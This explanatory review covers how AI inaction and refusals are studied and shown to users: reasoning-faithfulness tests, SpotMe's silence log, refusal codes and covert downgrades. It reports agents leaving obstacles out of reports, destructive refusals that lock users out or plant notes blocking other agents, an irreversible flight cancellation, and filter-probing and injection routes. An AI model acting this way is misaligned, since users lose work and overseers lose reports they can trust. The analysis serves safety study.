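Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i* (1 for a right decision, 0 for a wrong one), *r̄* is the average of the group's rewards and *s* is their standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the case.

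This is most likely to happen where the model is confidently wrong. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability that all *G* attempts agree as *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ, where *p* is the probability that the model decides a case correctly. With eight attempts, the probability of agreement is under 1% when *p* is 0.5 but 66% when *p* is 0.05.

Mendi and Bent tried one reward for correct decisions and another that also encouraged the model to depend on its reasoning. The resulting models scored 0.520 and 0.549, no clear change from 0.536. At first, about 15 of every 16 groups contained no disagreement. Doubling the number of attempts and varying them more reduced this to about 3 in 16, but the score still did not rise, so the lack of disagreement cannot fully explain the lack of improvement. However, they tracked progress on only 60 cases and could have missed a small improvement.

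Training could easily change how often the model spoke. When Mendi and Bent added a penalty for missed moments, the reasoning version missed only 16% of them, but it also spoke at 79% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Nama and colleagues trained a model that did not reason, and it quickly learned never to speak because random training batches contained about 28 silent examples for every 4 speaking ones. A model's account of the conversation is unlikely to include this kind of cause.

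### How tests of the reasoning can mislead

One way to test reasoning is to measure how much each step raises the probability of the final answer. In the conversation task, the model was almost certain of its decision whether the reasoning was intact, corrupted or missing. If the probability of silence is 0.999 both before and after a step, the measured effect of that step is zero, even if the step mattered.

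Probes, the small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, can have high accuracy without detecting anything if one outcome is much more common than the other. Suppose a model speaks at 130 of 1,000 moments. A probe that always predicts silence is right 87% of the time. A probe that detects 100 of the 130 speaking moments and wrongly flags 150 silent ones is right only 82% of the time, but it is far more informative. Mendi and Bent therefore relied on a ranking score, which measures how often a probe rates a random speaking moment above a random silent one. The always-silent probe scores 0.5, the same as chance.

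A probe can also detect clues in the text instead of a decision. In this dataset, many silent moments came from ordinary chat and the speaking moments came from constructed scenarios, so a probe could succeed by telling the two apart. When Mendi and Bent compared only similar scenarios, the probe's ranking score before reasoning was 0.66, close to the 0.63 scored by a simple classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. The probe's score stayed near that level through three quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.98 at the end. For the trained classifier, the score was already 0.997 before any output.

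Mendi and Bent conclude that the reasoning version forms its decision while it reasons, whereas the classifier commits immediately. The probe's low score at the start is good evidence that the decision was not already fixed, at least in these short scenarios, though the probe found a modest early signal in full conversations. The high score at the end is weaker evidence because the model has usually written its conclusion by then, and the probe may be picking up that text. Mendi and Bent give this warning about probes for the model's stated reasons, but it also applies to the decision. A text-only classifier that also reads the reasoning would be a better comparison.

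Studies of models that can call tools, such as search engines, give conflicting evidence about when a model decides whether to call one. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted whether a model would call a tool before it had written any reasoning, with ranking scores above 0.9. But the prompt lists the available tools, so its text may already show whether any of them fits the request.

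In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed this clue by comparing only prompts for which no suitable tool existed. Before Qwen3-4B began reasoning, a probe could hardly predict whether the model would call a tool anyway. The probe's average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.08 at that point to 0.68 at the end of the reasoning. When a suitable tool did exist, the model's failures to use it were fairly predictable from the start. A mistaken decision not to act may therefore form earlier than a mistaken decision to act, and the late decisions in the conversation task may not be typical of inaction.

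Esakkiraja and colleagues also changed the activations to make tool calls less likely, which gives stronger evidence than their probes do. In their strongest tests, this turned 11% to 58% of calls into decisions not to call. In one case, a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the unaltered model searched for one. The altered model wrote at length about whether the city name needed a state, then called the request "incomplete" and did not search. A reader of this reasoning would conclude that the missing state caused the inaction, but the researchers had caused it by changing the activations.

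### Removing the reasoning

A more direct test is to cut the reasoning short and see whether the decision changes. When Mendi and Bent kept only the first half, 28% of decisions changed. When they replaced the removed text with neutral filler of the same length, 40% changed. These results don't clearly show that the decisions depended on the missing half, because disrupting the reasoning pushes the model towards how it behaves without reasoning, which in this task means speaking almost every time.

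Even half of the real reasoning preserved about 13 percentage points more decisions than filler did, a difference too large to be chance. So the content matters, but much less than the first test suggests.

Nearly all the changes were from silence to speech, so decisions to stay silent looked much more dependent on reasoning than decisions to speak. This is partly an artefact, because a decision to speak has little room to change when the model's default is speaking. With a prompt that makes silence the default, as in Nama and colleagues' study, the changes might be from speech to silence instead.

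*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a related problem in tests that corrupt the reasoning behind ordinary answers. In the smaller models it covers, corrupting the end of the reasoning had a large effect mainly because the answer was written there. Removing the answer statement greatly reduced the effect.

The same weakness undermined the reward meant to make the reasoning more faithful, a 30% bonus for a correct decision that changed when the reasoning was cut short. A model can earn this bonus by depending on the presence of reasoning text, regardless of its content. Three runs with the bonus had content effects of 6, 8 and 11 percentage points, and three without it had effects of −7, 5 and 11. All six were below the original model's 13. Someone who compared only one run of each kind could have concluded that the bonus helped, harmed or did nothing.

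### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Even if the reasoning influences a decision, the stated reason may be wrong. Mendi and Bent sorted the stated reasons into five categories, such as correcting an error or defining a concept, and compared them with the categories in the source data. Agreement rose from 38% in the original model to 47% after training with the faithfulness bonus. But two people who sorted a sample by hand agreed only 38% of the time, so the categories are too vague to support a strong conclusion.

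A bigger problem is that all five categories are reasons to speak, so the analysis cannot show whether a model that wrote "the group is doing fine" stayed silent for that reason. People who read such explanations have a similar difficulty. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, the study of an assistant that watches a user's screen, one participant agreed that the assistant should stay silent but could not tell how it had inferred that no help was needed.

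Models may rarely consider silence as an option with its own advantages. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, gave 15 models useful messages and had them choose when to add each one to a real group chat. When the models decided to speak, 92.8% of the justifications in their reasoning were only that the message was relevant at that point. The models weighed waiting in just 0.14%. They spoke too early for every participant 46% of the time. These figures cover decisions to speak, so the reasoning before a silence could be different. But if models hardly ever consider waiting in their reasoning, that reasoning is unlikely to explain their silence well.

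In the opposite failure, the reasoning contains a good case for abstaining, but the model answers anyway. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a question asking what a 36-minute payphone call costs. The rate falls to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the question does not give the initial rate. A model will often note this, assume a rate and calculate a price.

On 404 unanswerable problems, Qwen3-4B's reasoning identified the flaw in nearly four out of five. It still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases, so a reader could not reliably infer from the diagnosis that the model would abstain.

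Li and Gu reduced this figure to 4.5% with ten training updates on the payphone question alone. They told a frozen copy of the model to abstain from unanswerable questions, then trained the original to match the copy's word-by-word probabilities. A probe could detect missing information equally well before and after training, so the training seems to have changed whether the model acted on what it had detected. Abstention on answerable problems rose only from 0% to 3.2%.

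The model kept its reasoning and made better decisions, which is evidence against a general trade-off between good decisions and readable reasoning. The method also avoids GRPO's problem, because the copy provides a training signal even when every attempt is wrong. But it works only if instructions alone already improve the model's behavior, and instructions have not reliably improved the timing of remarks.

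Reasoning also changes how often an agent does nothing, and the direction of the change depends on the task. It made Qwen3-8B much quieter in group conversations, and Ke and colleagues found that it led to fewer unnecessary tool calls but more omitted ones. The effect is reversed for unanswerable questions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models tend to abstain less well than versions of the same models without reasoning training. An auditor who turns on reasoning to find out why an agent stayed silent may therefore change whether it stays silent.

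### Real conversations and other kinds of inaction

Mendi and Bent's results come entirely from synthetic conversations. A language model wrote each conversation and chose where the assistant should speak, so a "missed" moment means only that the tested assistant stayed silent where that model had chosen for it to speak. The real participants in Wang and colleagues' chats all chose the same ideal moment for only 30% of the messages, although 77% had at least one moment that everyone found acceptable. A test that allows only one right moment counts a remark made one turn late as both a missed opportunity and an interruption.

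The detailed probes and the reinforcement learning also used only Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards. Mendi and Bent tested only the decisions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and prompting these models to reason raised one's score and lowered the other's. Nobody has repeated the full set of faithfulness tests on a leading model of late 2026.

Staying quiet in a chat is also only one kind of inaction, and a fairly harmless one. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that should refuse a task or stop partway through, for example because two sources conflict or a tool fails. An automated pipeline generated 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and abstain in the other. The best of 17 models handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

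Some agents took an irreversible step before abstaining. One cancelled a flight, found it could not book the replacement, and only then told the user. Its explanation for stopping may have been accurate, but the user had already lost the original seat. To test whether reasoning explains a halt like this, researchers would have to compare the reasoning with the order of the agent's actions as well as its final message.

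## Records and signals that make a non-response visible

An agent's silence is easier to explain if the system records that it considered acting and decided against it, because an observer can then question the record. Researchers have built an experimental assistant that logs its decisions to stay silent, and AI companies attach codes and notices to many refusals. These signals can show that a non-response was deliberate and which component produced it. They are less reliable evidence of the reason, and developers have some grounds for withholding the details.

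### An assistant that logs its silences

Khan and colleagues built SpotMe, a browser extension that helps people explore a public dashboard on fatal police use of force in the United States. Every 15 seconds, it sends a language model the last 30 seconds of screenshots, mouse and keyboard activity, and transcribed speech. The model decides whether to stay silent, ask if the user wants help, or help directly.

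SpotMe's model first summarises what the user seems to be doing and looks for one specific way to help. If it finds none, SpotMe stays silent; otherwise the model weighs four considerations. In an example from Khan and colleagues, a user says that 70% of the incidents in a chart involved Black people, but the chart shows 35%.

| Consideration | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence strength | How well does the context support the model's reading of the situation? | Strongly, since the spoken and displayed figures conflict |
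| Expected benefit | What would the help add? | The user gets the right figure |
| Cost of silence | What happens if SpotMe does nothing? | The user may carry on with the wrong figure |
| Cost of intervention | What happens if the help is mistaken or unwanted? | Little harm, because a mistake is unlikely |

The instructions don't weight these four considerations. The model makes a yes-or-no judgement from all of them, so unlike a classifier with a reject option, it has no threshold that anyone could report or vary. If the judgement is yes, the model first asks a short question when the answer would supply missing information needed to help, and otherwise helps directly. SpotMe then applies the user's settings, which can switch off a type of help, restrict the assistant to asking questions, or keep it silent.

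An audit panel lets the user look back at these decisions, including selected silences. It distinguishes three situations:

| Why SpotMe stayed silent | Example |
|---|---|
| It found no useful way to help | The user reads a chart correctly and moves on |
| It found a way to help but judged it not worthwhile | The user pauses over a label, which is weak evidence of confusion |
| The user's settings ruled the help out | The user has switched off help with interpreting patterns |

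The panel leaves out some silences. SpotMe can make a decision every 15 seconds, or up to 240 an hour, so it does not log repeated evaluations of an unchanged situation. It also skips an evaluation if the previous one is still running, which can happen because a decision took 13.2 seconds on average. If a moment has no entry, either nothing had changed or SpotMe made no decision.

The entries are justifications the model writes for the user, not a trace of its computation, so they may be as unfaithful as other written reasoning. The record of the settings is better evidence, because ordinary code enforces them. If the user has allowed only silence, SpotMe stays silent whatever the model concludes. It is harder to know whether SpotMe would have spoken without that setting. The software records which action the model would have preferred, but the model can already see the settings when it states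 that preference.

### What participants made of the log

Sixteen people tried SpotMe in remote sessions of about 90 minutes. They first used the assistant, then examined the audit panel, and finally changed the settings.

Three participants had at first taken SpotMe's silence for a delay or for waiting. One remembered thinking, "why is it taking so long?" After seeing the panel, another described the silence as "a calculated decision". All 16 participants agreed that seeing the silent decisions helped them understand how SpotMe decided when to step in, rating this 6.44 out of 7 on average.

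The researchers counted five participants who still disagreed with a decision or part of the justification they read. One accepted one silence but responded to another with "Don't stay silent next time." Another understood that SpotMe went quiet once they had found what they needed, but would have liked confirmation that they were in the right place. The five also include someone who came to approve of a silence they had first disliked, and someone who objected to the explanation for an intervention. So about three of the five saw a reason for a silence and still wanted help.

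Five participants could see what SpotMe had detected but not how it drew conclusions about them from it. One asked, "How would it know I'm confused?" An entry that lists only mouse movements and the conclusion that the user is confused leaves out the inference connecting them, which is what the user most needs to check.

The log may also make a quiet assistant more acceptable. Nine participants let SpotMe keep using the screen, their speech, and their mouse and keyboard activity, and four of them restricted it to asking first or staying silent. One said that being able to review silent decisions later had helped them choose the ask-first setting.

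The study had no comparison group, everyone went through the stages in the same order, and the ratings did not test understanding. Khan and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations increased trust without helping people verify what a system did. A stronger experiment would give one group real log entries and another group plausible entries from unrelated moments, then ask both to predict when SpotMe would next stay silent. If both groups rated the log equally highly but only the first could predict the silences, high ratings would be weak evidence that people understood them.

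### Named states for not acting

SpotMe leaves the final judgement to a language model. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, proposes fixed conditions instead. His Right-to-Act protocol checks each action that an AI system proposes, such as a payment or a change to a database, before the system carries it out. Each condition *C*ᵢ is either met (1) or not met (0) for a proposed action *a*:

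$$D(a) = \begin{cases} \text{ALLOW} & \text{if } C_i(a) = 1 \text{ for every } i \\ \text{NON-ACTION} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Non-action is a normal result here, not an error, and it can take the form of "defer", "escalate" or "request info". Lavi does not define these further, but the names suggest different next steps. "Request info" suggests that the system needs something from the person who sees it, while "escalate" suggests that another person now has the decision.

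In Lavi's example, an AI system proposes to disable a user's account immediately because of repeated automated flags, a resemblance to known abuse, a confident model and earlier suspicious activity. If these four signals score 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.7, their average is about 0.84, and a system that acts on any average above 0.8 would disable the account. But nobody has verified the context, and the signals might come from a hacked device or a group making false reports. If verification is a required condition, the protocol stops the action and escalates the case or asks for more information. The explanation is then short and useful, because it identifies the missing verification.

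Lavi also offers a proof that a weighted score cannot replace required conditions. One condition fails, but the other signals still raise the total enough to allow the action. This argument works only if the other signals can reach the threshold by themselves. With four yes-or-no conditions worth 0.25 each, a threshold of 0.75 allows an action that fails one of them, but a threshold of 1 allows only actions that meet all four, exactly as the protocol does. Lavi replies that such a score has become a set of hard conditions, which is fair, but it makes the result nearly true by definition.

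The account example has a similar weakness. None of the score's four signals measures whether anyone has verified the context, so the two systems disagree partly because only one of them has that information.

Lavi demonstrates nothing beyond the definition and the proof. The account suspension is hypothetical, and the paper describes no working system and no test with users. It also leaves each field to set the conditions, which is most of the difficulty. Ordinary code can check whether a payment has a second signature, but deciding whether there is "sufficient context" to disable an account takes judgement. If a language model makes that decision, the recorded reason is only as reliable as the model's judgement.

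### Codes and notices in current products

Commercial systems already label some non-responses. Anthropic's "refusal" code, which marks a filter's block, usually comes with one of five categories, and the category normally comes with a sentence of explanation for the user. Anthropic defines the categories as cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and everything else its usage policy restricts. The last category is so broad that an observer learns little from it beyond the fact that a filter acted.

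The signals differ between companies and between components:

| What happened | What the developer receives |
|---|---|
| A filter stopped a request to a Claude model | A successful response with the code "refusal" |
| A request to a Claude model failed a check on its input | An error in the 400 range |
| A Claude model reached its limit on rounds of tool use | The code "pause_turn" |
| OpenAI withdrew access to GPT-5.3-Codex over suspected cyber activity | An error with the code "cyber_policy" |

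*Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a company statement that includes the "cyber_policy" code. A developer who treats every error as a fault would misread the code.

Anthropic's documentation is also inconsistent about what the "refusal" code covers. Its guide to streaming refusals lists the model's own refusals as ordinary text, but its billing guide for Fable 5 says that both filter blocks and the model's own refusals return the code. One of the pages may be out of date. Until developers know which is right, they cannot tell from the code whether a refusal came from a filter or the model, especially when the category is empty.

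App users see notices instead of codes. OpenAI describes two for its GPT-5.6 models. From the first, users learn that a request needs additional safety checks, which can take extra time. The second, "This content can't be shown", appears if the response fails those checks. The first notice solves the problem SpotMe's users had with lag, because it gives the reason for the delay.

OpenAI's notice does not show what prompted the check. The content of the request can trigger one, and so can many recent requests about cybersecurity or biology. In the second case, OpenAI may temporarily check everything from that account, including requests about other subjects. Someone who gets the notice after asking for a recipe could waste time rewording a request that did not trigger the check. OpenAI also warns that a notice does not by itself mean that the company has found a policy violation.

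Claude users can misjudge why a block occurred. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the filters examine everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Text that the user did not write and has never seen may therefore cause a block.

### Requests passed to a weaker model

A company can also have a less capable model answer a declined request, which hides the refusal unless someone tells the user.

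When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used filters to detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or *distillation* (using a model's answers to train a competing one), and sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to tell users every time this happened and said it affected under 5% of sessions. The Claude apps show a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn off the switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

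Developers get a more detailed record if they turn on automatic switching. A marker in the response identifies the model that declined, the weaker model that took over and the category of the refusal. But the marker appears only where a model declines. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic's service can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model, and those responses have no marker. If Fable declines the third message in a conversation of ten, Opus may answer eight messages while the record contains one marker. Counting markers would therefore underestimate how often the weaker model answered, but checking the model name in each response avoids this error.

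Anthropic did not tell users about one restriction on Fable 5, and this hidden guardrail angered researchers. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it applied to cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. The model still replied, but Anthropic deliberately made its answers less effective. The company disclosed this only in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety and testing.

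Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or three requests in 10,000. The share would be much higher for the people it targeted. If ten requests in 10,000 concerned this kind of work, and the three affected requests were all among them, the restriction would weaken 30% of the answers about that work.

Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day of the release. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement explaining the company's original reasoning. According to the statement, a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible one can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives. The statement calls this choice "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests of this kind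 now go visibly to another model, and developers receive a category for them.

OpenAI had faced a similar question with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2 while the company was refining its notifications. In the statement quoted on the forum, OpenAI said it planned to add notices to all versions of Codex to tell users about the rerouting, which implies that some users did not yet get them. With GPT-5.6, a user whose request is under extra checks can choose to retry with a faster, weaker model, and OpenAI promises that this control will not switch models silently.

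### Obstacles that agents leave out

Codes and notices show when a component has stopped a request, but they do not help when an agent meets an obstacle, does what it can and then reports the job as finished.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests the company's newest models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The instructions probably did not make the models better able to notice a missing file, so at least some of the omissions seem to reflect what the models report rather than what they can notice.

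Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up sales from 12 monthly files, and the file for March is missing. If the agent adds up the other 11 and gives a total without mentioning March, the manager has no reason to suspect that the total is incomplete. A stop code would not reveal the omission, because the agent completed its turn normally.

How much a clean report is worth depends on how often the agent mentions its problems. If obstacles block part of 20% of tasks and the agent mentions 90% of them, about 2% of the reports that mention no obstacle conceal one. If it mentions only 60%, the figure rises to 9%. (These rates are illustrative.)

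OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". That label suggests that the model hides the obstacle, but an omission could also result from poorly summarising a long task. Asking the same agent directly whether anything had blocked its work would help distinguish the two. If it readily mentions the missing file, poor summarising becomes more plausible, whereas a false denial would be much stronger evidence of deception.

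When an agent tries to open a missing file, the software that runs its tools normally returns an error. A separate program could collect these errors and attach any that the final report omits, so developers would not have to rely on the agent's own account. This would reveal that the March file was missing, but only if the agent had tried to open it.

### Stopping without doing further harm

An agent can refuse openly and still do so badly. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a refusing agent should simply stop and tell the user that it cannot continue. The post objects to agents that act against the user as part of a refusal, for example by locking someone out of their own system or leaving notes in memory files to prevent other agents from completing the task. According to hadad, one such lockout at a startup lasted more than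 24 hours.

One argument for this rule is that agents make mistakes. In the post's example, routine maintenance at a hospital triggers a false alarm about hacking, and the agent locks the medical records. Another is that an attacker could get an innocent user locked out just by planting a file that makes them look malicious. Real criminals can run the agent in an isolated environment where it has nothing important to lock. The company can still ban an account or contact the authorities, but hadad wants the company, not the agent, to make that decision.

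These refusals are also harder to interpret, because a locked-out user sees much the same thing as someone whose system has failed or whose password has been stolen. Memory files may be even more confusing. A second agent could decline a task because of a note the first one left, and nothing in the user's request would explain why.

The post applies the same objection to some automatic model switching. An attacker can hide instructions for an agent in a web page, and if that text also triggers the cyber filter, the service switches the task to a weaker model that may be easier to manipulate. This attack is at least plausible, since Anthropic's filters examine web search results. Notifying the user does not remove the risk, because the weaker model may act before the user reads the notice.

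The post gives no figures on how common destructive refusals are. The rule to stop needs some qualification, because stopping halfway can itself do damage, as with the agent that cancelled a flight before finding that it could not book a replacement. An agent that stops should therefore also report what it has already done. Checking the conditions before each irreversible step, as Lavi proposes, would make this happen less often.

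### The costs of giving reasons

A detailed reason can help someone get around a safeguard. Suppose a request contains 64 phrases and one of them triggers the filter. If the service reports each block, an attacker can send half the phrases, see whether the filter reacts, and keep halving the suspicious part until they find the phrase, which takes six attempts. If the service weakens its answers without saying so, the attacker has to judge each time whether the answer is worse than it should be, which is slower and less certain. Real filters also consider context, so probing them takes more work, but a clear signal still helps the attacker.

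As a compromise, Anthropic currently discloses the block and usually its category, but not which words caused it. It also charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any output, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge applies to the categories for biology, competing AI models and extraction of reasoning, where the company measures few false positives.

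Visible safeguards may also affect a larger number of harmless requests. If attackers can probe a filter, its developer may have to make it broader. When Anthropic made the restriction on AI development visible, it warned users to expect more false positives. It published no figures for the two versions, so the size of any increase is unknown.

Users can report a mistaken block only if they know about it. Anthropic asks for these reports and uses them to narrow its filters. Without them, a developer's estimate that a hidden safeguard has a low false positive rate is harder to trust. Secrecy is also difficult to maintain. Criticism of the hidden restriction on Fable 5 began within hours of the release, and determined developers could have compared its answers with those of other models. The case for always disclosing that a safeguard acted therefore looks strong, and much stronger than the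 case for disclosing exactly what triggered it.

Logs have drawbacks. An assistant that makes 240 decisions an hour makes 1,920 in an eight-hour day, and few people would read even a tenth of them. Someone has to choose which silences to keep in the log, and a poor choice could discard the one that matters. Recording the evidence for each silence also means recording what the user was doing, which may be private. One participant in the SpotMe study wanted the system to ignore personal conversations with their husband while the dashboard was open.

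People may also change how they work once they know what an assistant responds to. Two participants altered their clicks or questions to suit SpotMe, one of them by highlighting text "on purpose". Three others expected to make an extra effort if they switched off one of its information sources. Khan and colleagues call this *legibility work*. It is a modest burden in a 90-minute session but could become tiring over months.

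An unreliable reason can be worse than no reason. Suppose a filter causes 70% of refusals and a missing document causes the other 30%. A user who knows these shares and gets no reason will assume it was the filter and be right 70% of the time. If the system gives reasons that are right only 60% of the time, a user who always believes them will do worse. Reasons with the same accuracy would help a user facing four equally likely causes, who would otherwise guess right only 25% of the time. Even an accurate label can mislead people who misunderstand it, as may have happened with the clinicians who read "the model defers to you".

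A system that cannot identify the cause of a non-response should leave the reason blank, as Anthropic does with its empty category. A blank gives a developer very little information, but a guessed category could lead them to fix the wrong thing.
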